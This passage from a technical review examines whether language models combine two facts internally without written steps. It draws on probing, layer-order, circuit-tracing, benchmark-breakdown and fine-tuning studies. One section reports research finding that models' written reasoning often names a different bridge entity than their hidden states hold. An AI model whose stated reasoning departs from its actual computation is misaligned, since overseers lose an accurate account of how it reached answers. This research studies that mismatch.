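The observed 46 percent is almost exactly what two independent tests would produce. Most of the apparent excess over 25 percent comes from each hop's own success rate, not from a tendency for the two hops to succeed together.

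The comparison is imprecise because the first hop peaks at layer 31 and the second at layer 30. No layer can have success rates above these peaks, so unrelated hops would be expected to succeed together at most 45 percent of the time at any single layer. If the rates were lower where the combined result peaked, there could be a real excess. For example, with rates of 66 and 63 percent, unrelated hops would succeed together 42 percent of the time, four points below the observed figure. With relation substitution, the product of the peaks is 40 percent, slightly above the observed 38. That doesn't mean the hops tend to exclude each other, because the first hop peaked at layer 20, far from the second-hop peak.

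A better test would compare prompts within one layer. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prompts pass the first-hop test and 640 pass the second. About 448 would pass both if the two results were independent. If 520 pass both, the second hop succeeds in 74 percent of the prompts where the first succeeded (520/700) but only 40 percent of the others (120/300). This difference could still arise because some relation pairs are easier for both hops, so the comparison should be repeated within each relation pair.

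The gradient test still provides evidence for part of the pathway. Increasing the recall of the bridge entity moved the model's prediction toward the single-hop answer more often than chance, so the representation of the bridge can influence the answer. But the combined average does not show that the bridge description activates this representation in the same prompts where it influences the answer. When both rates are very high, some prompts must pass both tests. If 90 percent pass each test, at least 80 percent must pass both, and a few of Yang and colleagues' relation pairs came close to these rates.

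Yang and colleagues' method could also miss real two-hop reasoning. It examines one layer at a time and only one way of representing the bridge entity, while a model may spread the computation over several layers and tokens. They therefore regard their results as a possible lower bound, but the results aren't evidence that two-hop reasoning occurred where the method didn't detect it.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

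If latent reasoning proceeds step by step, the model should identify the bridge entity in an earlier layer than the answer, because the second lookup depends on the first. *Hopping Too Late* supports this order for two-hop questions, finding that the bridge entity appears in early layers and the second hop takes place later.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested the prediction on chains of two to four hops from MQuAKE. They used GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B, and kept only the chains for which the model answered the full question and every single-hop question correctly. They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the head entity and at the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain could be decoded.

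For Llama 3 8B, before any filtering of the Patchscopes outputs, the results were:

| Hops | Average first layer for the first bridge entity, at the head entity | Average first layer for the answer, at the last token | Questions where the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues call the reversed order "layer-order inversion". It occurs in some individual two-hop questions but not in the two-hop averages, although they state that it does not occur in two-hop questions. The percentages include only questions where both entities could be decoded: 258 two-hop, 185 three-hop and 116 four-hop.

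If the timing is accurate, the inversion is a serious problem for the strict step-by-step account, because an answer that appears in layer 4 can't result from a bridge entity that the model first identifies in layer 6.

Liu and colleagues propose that feed-forward blocks in early layers recall many facts related to the words so far, including some that belong to later hops, and that attention in deeper layers then extracts the information that fits the question. Some of the early recall happens at the last token, where the whole question is available. This recall can favor the right answer even if the model hasn't worked through the chain, and Liu and colleagues compare it to intuition.

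On this account, a model can reach an answer by several routes at once. Written for two hops, the probability of the right answer is roughly the sum of:

- P(step-by-step route) × P(bridge given the head entity and first relation) × P(answer given the bridge and second relation)
- P(direct route) × P(answer given the direct route)
- the contributions of any other routes

Looking up facts in sequence is then one of several ways a model can reach the answer. It may contribute most in short chains, while answering directly may matter more when the chain is long or the model is weak.

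To test whether the early signal influences the answer, Liu and colleagues ran the model with noise added to the head entity. They then inserted single activations from this noisy run into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than those at the head entity, and their effect increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last few tokens had much less effect than the head entity.

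This weakens the case for their account, because its two main pieces of evidence come from different models. In the four-hop averages, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity in Llama 3, where the early signal at the last token had little influence. In GPT-J, where that signal had influence, the answer appeared after the first bridge entity, at around layer 9 rather than layer 5. An answer that is readable early may therefore be present but not needed for the output, like "Texas" at the last token in Gemma.

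The timing is also uncertain. An entity's first layer is the earliest one where it is successfully decoded, so a single accidental match can make it seem to appear too early. Liu and colleagues tried to remove such matches by keeping only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer still came first on average, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they applied this filter across the whole dataset. The bridge entity could also be present before Patchscopes can decode it. In Gemma, the logit lens similarly detected the state 15 layers later than the Jacobian lens did.

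Another possible explanation is memorization. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens on a model at different stages of training. While the model was memorizing two-hop answers, the answer became probable before the bridge entity had clearly formed. After the model had begun to generalize, the bridge entity formed by layer 5 and the answer's probability started to rise in layer 6. An early answer can therefore be a sign of a shortcut. Liu and colleagues allow for this, since they treat a shortcut as a case where the direct route determines the answer. Repeating their test on questions filtered like those in SOCRATES would show whether inversion persists when the head entity and answer rarely appear together.

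### Two routes in the same answer

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used circuit tracing, which tracks how one internal component influences another.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute made of 30 million components, called features, to replace the model's feed-forward blocks. A feature is often active for one recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a single prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each feature influenced the others and the output, removed those with little effect, and grouped the rest by meaning. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the main influences on the answer.

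In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the features for Dallas connected to those for Texas. The word "capital" separately activated a group of features that make the model name a capital city. These features and the Texas features together raised the probability of "Austin".

The researchers tested this map on Claude itself by suppressing each group of features:

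- Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. The model then answered with other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for naming a capital but had little effect on Texas.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

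These results and the change in Claude's answer when California replaces Texas both fit the graph. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

The experiments don't measure how much the direct route contributes when the model runs without intervention. The method also copies attention from the original model instead of explaining it, so the graph can't show why the model moves information about Texas from one token to another. The example was also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

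The Dallas example fits Liu and colleagues' view that several routes can contribute to one answer, but it also contains a clear chain of lookups. The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they first appear. They differ mainly on which route usually determines the answer, and a single well-understood prompt can't settle that. A model with a direct route may still combine the facts, and it may also represent the bridge entity without using it to reach the answer.

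### Comparing hidden and written bridge entities

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can compare the bridge entity in the text with the one in its hidden states. In September 2026 Hong and colleagues did this with questions from TwoHopFact. They told three models to name the bridge entity, use it to find the answer, and then state the answer. They probed for the correct bridge entity in the hidden states at the end of the head entity's name, both in the question and in the first written step.

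| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the correct bridge and the text names it | 12.2% | 11.1% | 16.4% |
| Probe finds the correct bridge but the text doesn't name it | 17.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Text names a bridge that the probe doesn't find | 32.0% | 42.9% | 54.3% |
| Neither gives the correct bridge, including cases where both give the same wrong one | 38.4% | 45.9% | 29.3% |

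For one question, Llama wrote that PopCap Games had developed the video game *Plane Crazy*, while the probe found the correct developer, InnerWorkings. Overall, Llama's text left out the correct bridge entity in more than half of the cases where the probe found it.

In all three models, the most common mismatch was that the text named a bridge entity the probe didn't detect. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model then reached its answer through a shortcut, without recalling the bridge entity internally. The evidence for this is weak, because a model that writes "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber" must have retrieved Justin's name by the time it writes it. The probe covered only the end of Hailey Bieber's name, in one layer, so it would miss a name the model retrieved later, at "is". The mismatch shows that the bridge entity wasn't detectable where the researchers looked, but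 the model may still have used it to find the answer.

The tuned lens and the probe agreed in 86 to 92 percent of cases, but in most of these neither found the bridge entity. Such agreement is less informative than it seems, because two methods that examine the same positions can miss the same information.

Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make the text match the probe more often. In Qwen3 8B, the largest change was that the model stopped naming bridge entities the probe couldn't find. To check whether training had also changed how the models reached their answers, the researchers replaced the hidden state for the bridge entity with one from a randomly chosen question. Among cases where the text had come to match the probe better, the replacement changed the output 61.2 percent of the time before training and 64.5 percent after. The similar rates suggest that training mainly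 changed what the models wrote. The rates are weaker evidence that the models used the bridge entity, because any change in the output counted, including one caused by disruption. A stricter test would count how often the model gave the answer that belonged to the inserted bridge entity.

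## Breaking results down by the relations that link the facts

Qwen 2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, can immediately name the national anthem of the country that is home to the Royal University of Law and Economics. The country is Cambodia and the anthem is "Nokor Reach". The same model knows that Nyenrode Business University dates from 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. But when it has to name the winner in the university's founding year, it answers Albert Camus. Both examples come from Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, who found the same difference across the questions in SOCRATES. The best models of 2024 had these latent composability scores:

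| Model | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The difference was far smaller when the models wrote out their steps. GPT-4o scored 92.8 percent over the whole set, and since almost all the questions have a year as the bridge entity, it must have done about as well on those. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with written steps, it had named the wrong bridge entity in 96 percent of cases, so it rarely had trouble with the second fact once it had written the right year. Asking it to think step by step "only internally", with a hint to work out the year first, didn't help, and it scored 6.1 percent.

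These models are now old, and nobody seems to have published SOCRATES scores by type of bridge entity for their successors. Greenblatt's dataset allows a rough comparison, because most of its two-hop questions have a whole number as the bridge entity. GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of them correctly, close to the 2024 scores on questions whose bridge entity is a year, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent correctly with filler. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, identifying the inventor only as the namesake of Belgrade's airport. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 20 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30 percent. Newer models can clearly use a number as a bridge entity, but it is not known whether they still do better with countries.

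### What the overall score measures

An overall score is an average of the scores for each type of question, weighted by how common each type is:

overall score = sum over types of (share of questions × score)

Of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES, 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity, 166 a country, 58 a university and 33 a city. Applying Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores to these counts gives:

(6,975 × 6.7% + 166 × 82.6%) / 7,232 = 8.4%

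That matches the published score even if the model got every university and city question wrong. The match is partly luck, because the published score covers only usable cases. Still, the overall score is close to the score for years plus a small amount for countries.

If country and year questions had equal weight, the same model with the same answers would score about 45 percent. With nine country questions for every year question, it would score 75 percent. The weights can also change which model comes first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 8.4 to 7.6 percent on the full set, but GPT-4o leads by 45.1 to 44.7 percent with equal weights, though neither lead means much.

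The mix of question types in SOCRATES is a side effect of filtering. An anthem and a university from the same country often appear in one document, so the corpus search removed most of the country questions. About 32,000 questions remained. Yang, Kassner and colleagues then discarded many of the year questions, but year questions still made up 96 percent of the rest.

Other datasets have a very different mix. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) extends Biran and colleagues' dataset to several languages, with questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" Country of citizenship is the first relation in 10,468 of its questions, so at least that many have a country as the bridge entity. A model could score much higher on this dataset than on SOCRATES without being better at combining facts.

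### How certain is the score for countries?

Even if every country question had been usable, Claude's 82.6 percent would rest on only 166 of them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues don't give the actual number, but it can be estimated. Claude's 434 right answers and its overall score of 8.4 percent imply about 5,170 usable questions. For the scores on countries and years to average out to 8.4 percent, roughly 100 of these must have been country questions. The 95 percent confidence interval depends on the number:

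| Usable country questions | Plausible range for a score of 82.6% |
|---|---|
| 166 (the maximum) | 76% to 88% |
| 100 (the estimate) | 74% to 89% |
| 30 (the minimum that the researchers set for several comparisons) | 66% to 92% |

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions aren't independent. If several universities are in Cambodia, a model that has trouble recalling "Nokor Reach" may miss all of them. Chance still can't explain the difference between countries and years, since even 66 percent is far above 6.7 percent, but it could easily explain the two-point difference between Claude and GPT-4o.

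A bigger problem is that the two groups differ in more than the bridge entity. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem and 138 start from a university. Of the 6,975 year questions, 5,118 ask for the winner of a Nobel Prize or the Masters golf tournament, and 6,257 start from a person. The published comparison is therefore mostly between questions about the anthem of a university's country and questions about who won a prize or tournament in the year a person was born. A fairer comparison could use only the questions that start from a university, of which 138 have a country as the bridge entity and 716 have a year.

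### Fifty-two relation pairs in LLaMA-2

In their study of LLaMA-2's hidden states, Yang and colleagues had already found large differences between relation pairs. For each pair, they counted the prompts that passed both of their tests, one for each hop.

With entity substitution, the 7B model showed what the paper calls relatively strong evidence of both hops for seven of the 52 relation pairs, the 13B model for three, and the 70B model for 12, or 23 percent. With relation substitution, the numbers were three, three and nine.

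The threshold for strong evidence was 64 percent, the square of 80 percent. If each hop succeeded in 80 percent of prompts and the two were independent, both would succeed in 64 percent. The paper's abstract, however, states that for certain types of relations the models use the two-hop pathway in "more than 80% of the prompts", and the introduction applies that figure to the 23 percent of pairs. The count of 12 shows only that both tests succeeded in more than 64 percent of those pairs' prompts, so it doesn't support the 80 percent figure.

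These are some of the strongest pairs, each with the success rate in its best layer:

| Relation pair | Prompts | Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a given capital, then its anthem | 204 | Both hops, entity substitution | 68% | 82% | 66% |
| Country with a given capital, then its anthem | 204 | Both hops, relation substitution | 74% | 82% | 68% |
| Country with a given anthem, then its president | 38 | Second hop only | 84% | 89% | 82% |
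| A person's undergraduate university, then its founder | 1,122 | Second hop only | 86% | 81% | 82% |

The capital and anthem pair passed the threshold in every model and with both substitutions, but it exceeded 80 percent only in the 13B model. Yang and colleagues describe some other pairs as showing weak or almost no evidence, but give no rates for them in the text. In the 7B model, the highest average over all prompts in any layer was 46 percent, so some pairs must fall below that.

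Small samples make some of these rates unreliable. At least eight pairs have fewer than 50 prompts. For the anthem and president pair, a rate of 82 percent from 38 prompts is compatible with a true rate from 67 to 91 percent. Choosing the best layer also pushes the rates up. The smallest pair has 31 prompts, and if its true rate were 50 percent, its measured rate in any given layer would still exceed 64 percent about 7 percent of the time. The 70B model has 80 layers in which this could happen, although neighboring layers tend to produce similar results.

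Two of the three pairs in the table have a country as the bridge entity, which fits the later result on SOCRATES. This agreement is suggestive at best, because the LLaMA-2 study did not filter out shortcuts and measured changes inside the model rather than whether its answers were correct.

### Did the model practice the combination in training?

Yang, Kassner and colleagues suspect that models meet facts about countries together, or in combination, more often during training. They call this speculative.

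The model has probably not read the two facts side by side. The researchers' corpus search should have removed the question if any document named both the Cambodian university and "Nokor Reach". They also checked the country questions against Google Search and removed more of them, and the scores of the five models with enough questions left fell by only 3 percent of their value on average. However, the model may have read texts that combine the second fact with a different first fact, such as an article about a Cambodian athlete that mentions her country's anthem.

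Experiments with small models suggest that this could be enough. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports on an eight-layer model trained from scratch on symbols. The training data contained every individual fact but only some of the two-hop questions. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions if their second fact had been the second hop of a training question, even if their first fact had never appeared in a two-hop training question. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long the model was trained.

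For SOCRATES, this would mean that models have had practice getting from an unnamed country to its anthem, but little practice getting from an unnamed year to its Nobel laureate. This seems plausible, since people often write about "her home country" and its customs but hardly ever about the laureate of the year someone was born.

Karmim and colleagues found that when extra training text combined two facts about invented people but always named the bridge entity, two-hop accuracy stayed at about 2 percent. When the text left the bridge entity out, accuracy reached 54 percent with ordinary sentences and 71 percent with a structured data format. An encyclopedia article that spells out each step may therefore be poor training for answering without steps. The improvement did not carry over to other people with the same relations, so the researchers suspect that the model learned associations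 specific to each person instead of a general method.

Balesni and colleagues found that models scored above chance on invented facts if both facts had appeared in the same fine-tuning document, even with each step spelled out. They tentatively suggest that the head entity then directly predicts the answer. That would be a shortcut, which SOCRATES should exclude.

None of these experiments shows what happened in the training of GPT-4o or Claude. Karmim and colleagues used only two relations between people, *friend* and *enemy*, and they leave open whether related facts in long natural documents have the same effect as their special training text.

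### Are the facts equally well known?

SOCRATES includes a question only if the model answers both single-hop questions correctly, but two facts can pass this check without being equally easy to recall. Many details in a text about a university reveal its country, such as the language, the city and the names of the staff, while a person's year of birth may appear only once. A model might therefore learn the country well and the year only weakly, and a weakly learned fact may be enough for a direct question but not for use in a second lookup.

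The filter for guessable countries may add to the difference. The researchers dropped a question if GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku could guess the country from the name of the university or person. The stronger models in the test may be better at guessing, which would make the first hop easier for countries than for years.

Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent on Greenblatt's easier set of two-hop questions, which was meant to use better-known facts. We would expect this if familiarity matters. Scores can also differ widely when the bridge entity is nearly always a number, so the type of bridge entity can't fully explain them.

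But the easier set differs in other ways. It has no questions about award winners, so the model never needs to add 1900 to the number first. It also leaves out the number of seats in state legislatures, so the first facts changed as well as the second. Opus 4 may have gained from better-known facts, different relations or having one less step to compute.

Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60 to 53 percent on the same set, which suggests that the difficulty of a relation pair depends on the model. If Gemini recalls award winners unusually well, as Greenblatt suspects, a set without them would be harder for Gemini and easier for Opus 4. But Greenblatt also says that Gemini's behavior can be erratic under this setup, and a seven-point fall is small enough that this, or the changed examples in the prompt, could have affected the result.

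### Does the number of possible bridge entities matter?

A model might combine facts more easily when there are few possible bridge entities, because each one then appears in more of the training text. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that multi-hop reasoning is harder for relations of high arity, meaning roughly those with many possible values. Yang, Kassner and colleagues cite this result and classify relations with years as high-arity.

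The proof covers transformers with a single layer. Models with dozens of layers are thought to combine facts by identifying the bridge entity in one layer and using it in a later one, which a single-layer model can't do. We therefore can't infer from the proof what GPT-4o should be able to do.

The counts also don't fit this explanation well. There are about 195 countries, but fewer than 130 years can be the bridge entity, because the modern Summer Olympics began in 1896 and the other events and prizes in SOCRATES began later. If a small number of options made the task easy, years should be at least as easy as countries. The number of facts the model associates with each option may matter more. A country has one national anthem, while a year has hundreds of winners, hosts and champions, and the model has to pick the right one.

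An experiment could vary the number of bridge entities directly. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses one artificial dataset with 500 entities and 20 relations and another with 250 entities and 10 relations. The number of entities and the number of relations change together, so a difference in scores between the datasets wouldn't show which one caused it.

### Are numbers harder to use than names?

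A model may represent "1984" less distinctly than "Cambodia", since the same digits also appear in prices, page numbers and the title of a novel. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, a small open model. They applied Patchscopes to the hidden state at the end of the bridge description, using questions for which the model knew both facts. Patchscopes produced the bridge entity more often for countries than for years. This suggests that part of the difference arises at the first hop, before the model has to retrieve the anthem or the prizewinner.

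However, the method may be biased toward names. The prompt that received the hidden state used StarCraft, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung as examples, each followed by a description. A year fits that pattern less naturally, so the model might fail to write "1984" even if the hidden state encodes it.

Models can also fail when the bridge entity is a name. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on short prompts that supplied the facts. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The bridge entity is a person and the answer is a year. The 8B transformers were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of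 background text. Versions of the task that did not involve birth years gave no better results. These models had to find facts in the prompt instead of recalling them, but the result is still a reason not to treat years as uniquely difficult.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

These explanations overlap in any set of real questions. To separate them, an experiment has to change one cause and keep the others fixed:

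| Possible cause | A comparison that would isolate it | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in training | Use the same relations, but let only some of the second facts appear in combinations during training | *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* did this with symbols in a small model; nobody has done it with a large model and real facts |
| Familiarity | Compare well-known and obscure facts within one relation pair | Greenblatt compared better-known facts with the full set, but the relations changed too |
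| Number of bridge entities | Vary the number, with equal training on each one | *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* varied entities and relations together |
| Numbers or names | Reach the same answer through a number in one version and a name in the other | Yang, Kassner and colleagues compared countries with years, which also changes the facts |

Balesni and colleagues' method would suit the last comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on facts that link fictional people to real things, such as a favorite programming language, and then asked about the real thing without naming it. The model can't already associate a fictional person with the answer, and every first fact gets the same amount of training. Across 17 sets of such facts and 63 types of question, the model answered about 20 percent correctly without writing out steps. It could recall the second fact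 about 65 percent of the time, so it combined the facts in at most about 31 percent of the cases where it could recall both.

To compare numbers with names, a tester could teach one copy of the model that a fictional person's favorite element is technetium, and another copy that the person's favorite number is 43. The tester would then ask the first copy for the symbol of the person's favorite element, and the second for the symbol of the element whose atomic number is the person's favorite number. Both answers should be "Tc". The tester would also need to check that each copy can give the symbol when the question names the element or the number directly, because "technetium" may be a stronger cue than "element 43".

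Existing questions would be enough to test the effect of familiarity. SOCRATES has 4,484 questions about who won a prize in the year a given person was born. A tester could sort them by how many documents mention the person and the birth year together, and see whether accuracy rises with that number. If accuracy rose steeply, much of the difference between countries and years might come from how well the model has learned the first fact.

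### How to report results by relation pair

A report should give a row for each relation pair, with the number of questions, the number that were usable for the model, and how many of those it answered correctly. The row should also include a confidence interval, the scores on both single-hop questions, and the score with written steps. If the model also scores low with written steps, the wording or the answer key may be at fault.

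Grouping by type of bridge entity can't replace grouping by relation pair, because one pair can dominate a type, as anthem questions do among the country questions. Type is still useful as a second level of grouping when pairs have few questions. Seven of the 17 relation pairs in SOCRATES have fewer than 30 questions even before exclusions. At a score of 80 percent, the margin of error with 22 questions is about 17 points either way, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 250 questions.

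If the report gives a single overall figure, it should state how the relation pairs are weighted. A plain average over questions reflects the dataset's mix of relation pairs. Giving each pair equal weight makes the average depend less on how many questions the filters left for each pair, but a pair with two questions then counts as much as one with 4,484. A tester can set a minimum size, such as 100 usable questions, and average only over the pairs that reach it. When the report compares two models, each row needs to use the same questions for both.

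The tester should choose which relation pairs to compare before seeing the scores, because among 50 pairs with no real difference from the average, two or three will appear to differ at the usual 5 percent level. Retesting the highest- and lowest-scoring pairs with new head entities would show whether the difference comes from the relations or only from the particular questions used.

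## Finding out why a model fails when it knows both facts

Qwen 2 72B correctly gave the year Nyenrode Business University was founded and the winner of that year's literature prize, but it named the wrong laureate when one question combined the two facts. Scores by relation pair show where such failures are common, but not what goes wrong inside the model. To find the cause, researchers have tried to repair failed answers by changing the model's hidden states, and to reproduce the failures by controlling how a model learns each fact.

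### A bridge entity that arrives too late

Biran and colleagues proposed that models often identify the bridge entity so deep in the network that the remaining layers don't store the fact needed for the second lookup. A model could then fail on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" but correctly complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because the name in the second prompt is available from the first layer.

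To test this, they collected between 202 and 595 failures from each of six models, all cases where the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly but missed the two-hop question. Using Patchscopes, they found the bridge entity at the end of the head entity's name in 41 to 78 percent of these failures, depending on the model, so the first lookup had often worked.

If lateness causes the failures, the bridge entity should appear in later layers when the model fails than when it succeeds. These are the average layers where Patchscopes first found it:

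| Model | Number of layers | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

The bridge entity appeared later in failures for four of the six models and earlier for the other two, but most of the differences were small. The averages also leave out every failure in which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity. On their own, the averages are weak evidence for the explanation.

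### Back-patching

A stronger test is to make the bridge entity available earlier and see whether the answer changes. Biran and colleagues do this with a method they call back-patching. They run the model on a question it got wrong and save a hidden state from a later layer, for example the state at "Imagine" after layer 15. They then rerun the question, insert the saved state at the same word after layer 5, and let the model continue. If the saved state encodes John Lennon, the model now has ten more layers to look up his wife. The researcher doesn't need to know the bridge entity, and the method adds no information from outside the question.

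In up to 66 percent of the failures, at least one back-patch produced the right answer. That figure comes from choosing the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the results. A model with 32 layers offers 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If every patch had only a 0.2 percent chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the patches were independent, at least one of the 496 would succeed for 63 percent of questions:

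1 − 0.998^496 = 0.63

Accidents probably explain much less than this, because neighboring layers give similar results and a random disturbance rarely produces one particular name. The figure does show that many of these models could reach the answer from information they had already computed. But the calculation shows why the figure can't be read as the share of failures caused by a late bridge entity. It also isn't the accuracy back-patching would give in practice, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

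A tester can get a more useful figure by choosing one pair of layers using half of the failures and testing it on the other half. Running the same search with states from unrelated questions would show how many successes are accidental. The tester should also back-patch questions that the model answered correctly, since a patch that repairs some answers may spoil others.

### When the bridge entity competes with the answer

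*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied a harder wording, "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model reads the head entity before either relation, so it can't identify Mozart's mother until it reaches the word "mother". On 568 questions in which all three entities are people, LLaMA 2 7B ranked the right answer (Leopold) above two likely mistakes in 52.3 percent of cases. It ranked the bridge entity (Maria) highest of the three in 42.4 percent and the head entity's own spouse (Constanze) highest in 5.3 percent, so the bridge entity accounted for nearly nine in ten of the mistakes.

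The model has the same hidden states at "mother" whether the text continues with "is" or "'s spouse is", because a token can't attend to later tokens. In the upper layers, those states already favor the output "Maria", which would be correct for the shorter sentence. When the last token takes information from them at around layer 28 of a model whose last layer is 31, the few remaining layers use Maria's features to raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied information raises the score of "Maria" even more.

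This partly supports the late-bridge explanation, since more layers after the transfer would strengthen "Leopold" further. But the second lookup does begin in these failures, and the model outputs a competing name instead of the lookup's result. A tester who records only that the answer was wrong would miss this difference.

Yu and colleagues designed back attention to let an early layer use hidden states from later layers. The model first processes the question normally. An added attention module then draws on the later layers' hidden states at every position, and the model runs again with the result added to the early layer. In the Mozart example, the module learned to bring the hidden states at "mother" in layers 27 to 30 into layer 6 at the last token.

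With the module in layer 6, accuracy on two-hop questions from Biran's dataset rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 8.8 to 40.1 percent for Mistral 7B. But the researchers fine-tuned the module on the task, while the original models had no comparable training, so some of the gain may come from learning the answer format or the kinds of answers to expect. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning an equally large module that has no access to later layers.

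A smaller experiment controls for this better by training three models from scratch on sums of two and three numbers. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8 percent accuracy, a two-layer transformer 92.5 percent, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8 percent. All three received the same training, so the added route from the layer's output back to its input must account for most of the improvement. This is evidence that such a route can replace a layer, though addition is a different task from recalling facts such as who married whom.

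### Two facts learned by fine-tuning

Researchers can't easily find out how a pretrained model learned that John Lennon performed "Imagine", but they can control how it learns an invented fact. Balesni and colleagues used invented facts to study the two-hop curse, in which a model answering without chain of thought fails to use a fact learned by fine-tuning as one step of a two-hop answer.

The main experiment used 693 invented chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 chains, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps. These chains were meant to teach the model to combine facts. For the other 243, the model saw only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers then tested it on the two-hop questions.

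All four models stayed at chance on this test when they answered without written steps, although they had learned the individual facts. Accuracy alone could hide partial learning, so the researchers also measured the two open models' loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right answer. The loss was almost the same for the right cities as for cities shuffled at random among the questions, so learning the individual facts had given these models no detectable preference for the right city.

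They then tried two repairs on Llama 3 8B. The first addressed a possibility suggested by the late-bridge explanation, that the model stored some second facts in earlier layers than the first facts they depended on. If that were the only problem and facts were spread at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy would be about 50 percent, not at chance. They still forced the order by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, before training all layers on two-hop questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. This staged training also made the model worse at single-hop questions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

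The other repair added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10, at the end of the bridge description. One version trained the hidden state to predict the spouse's name through the logit lens, and the other trained it to resemble the model's input vector for that name. Both worked on the training questions but failed on new ones. On the new questions, the hidden states still didn't represent the right spouse, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have used a correct bridge entity if it had one.

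When only the first fact was invented, as in the test described earlier with fictional people and real things, Llama 3 8B answered about 20 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers ruled out differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing as the reason this result differed from the one with two invented facts.

Some of the 20 percent comes from guessing, because some questions have few plausible answers. Shi later reran a version of this benchmark and found that the same model scored 8 percent before learning any of the invented facts and 17 percent afterwards. It scored 67 percent when the question named the bridge entity. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore gained only 9 of the 59 points between the guessing score and the score with the bridge entity named.

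Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to play two roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. A hidden state that is good for producing the name may be useless for looking up facts about Hay. Writing out the steps avoids this problem because the model outputs the name in one pass and reads it as input in the next. The researchers leave open why models are better at combining an invented fact with one from pretraining than at combining two invented facts. They considered whether models represent facts from pretraining differently from facts learned by fine-tuning, but point out that this wouldn't explain why models can combine one of each.

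### Learning the facts together or apart

Models combined two invented facts with better-than-chance accuracy when both appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the facts had to be adjacent by placing other sentences between them. Sentences about the height and hobbies of the couple they described barely lowered accuracy. Facts about three other couples lowered it more, and facts about ten reduced it to chance. Even with ten, the loss stayed better than chance, so the model had learned a weak preference for the right city.

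Success when the two facts share a document is weaker evidence of latent reasoning than the 20 percent success rate with separately learned facts, because a shared document also lets the model use the shortcut from the head entity to the answer.

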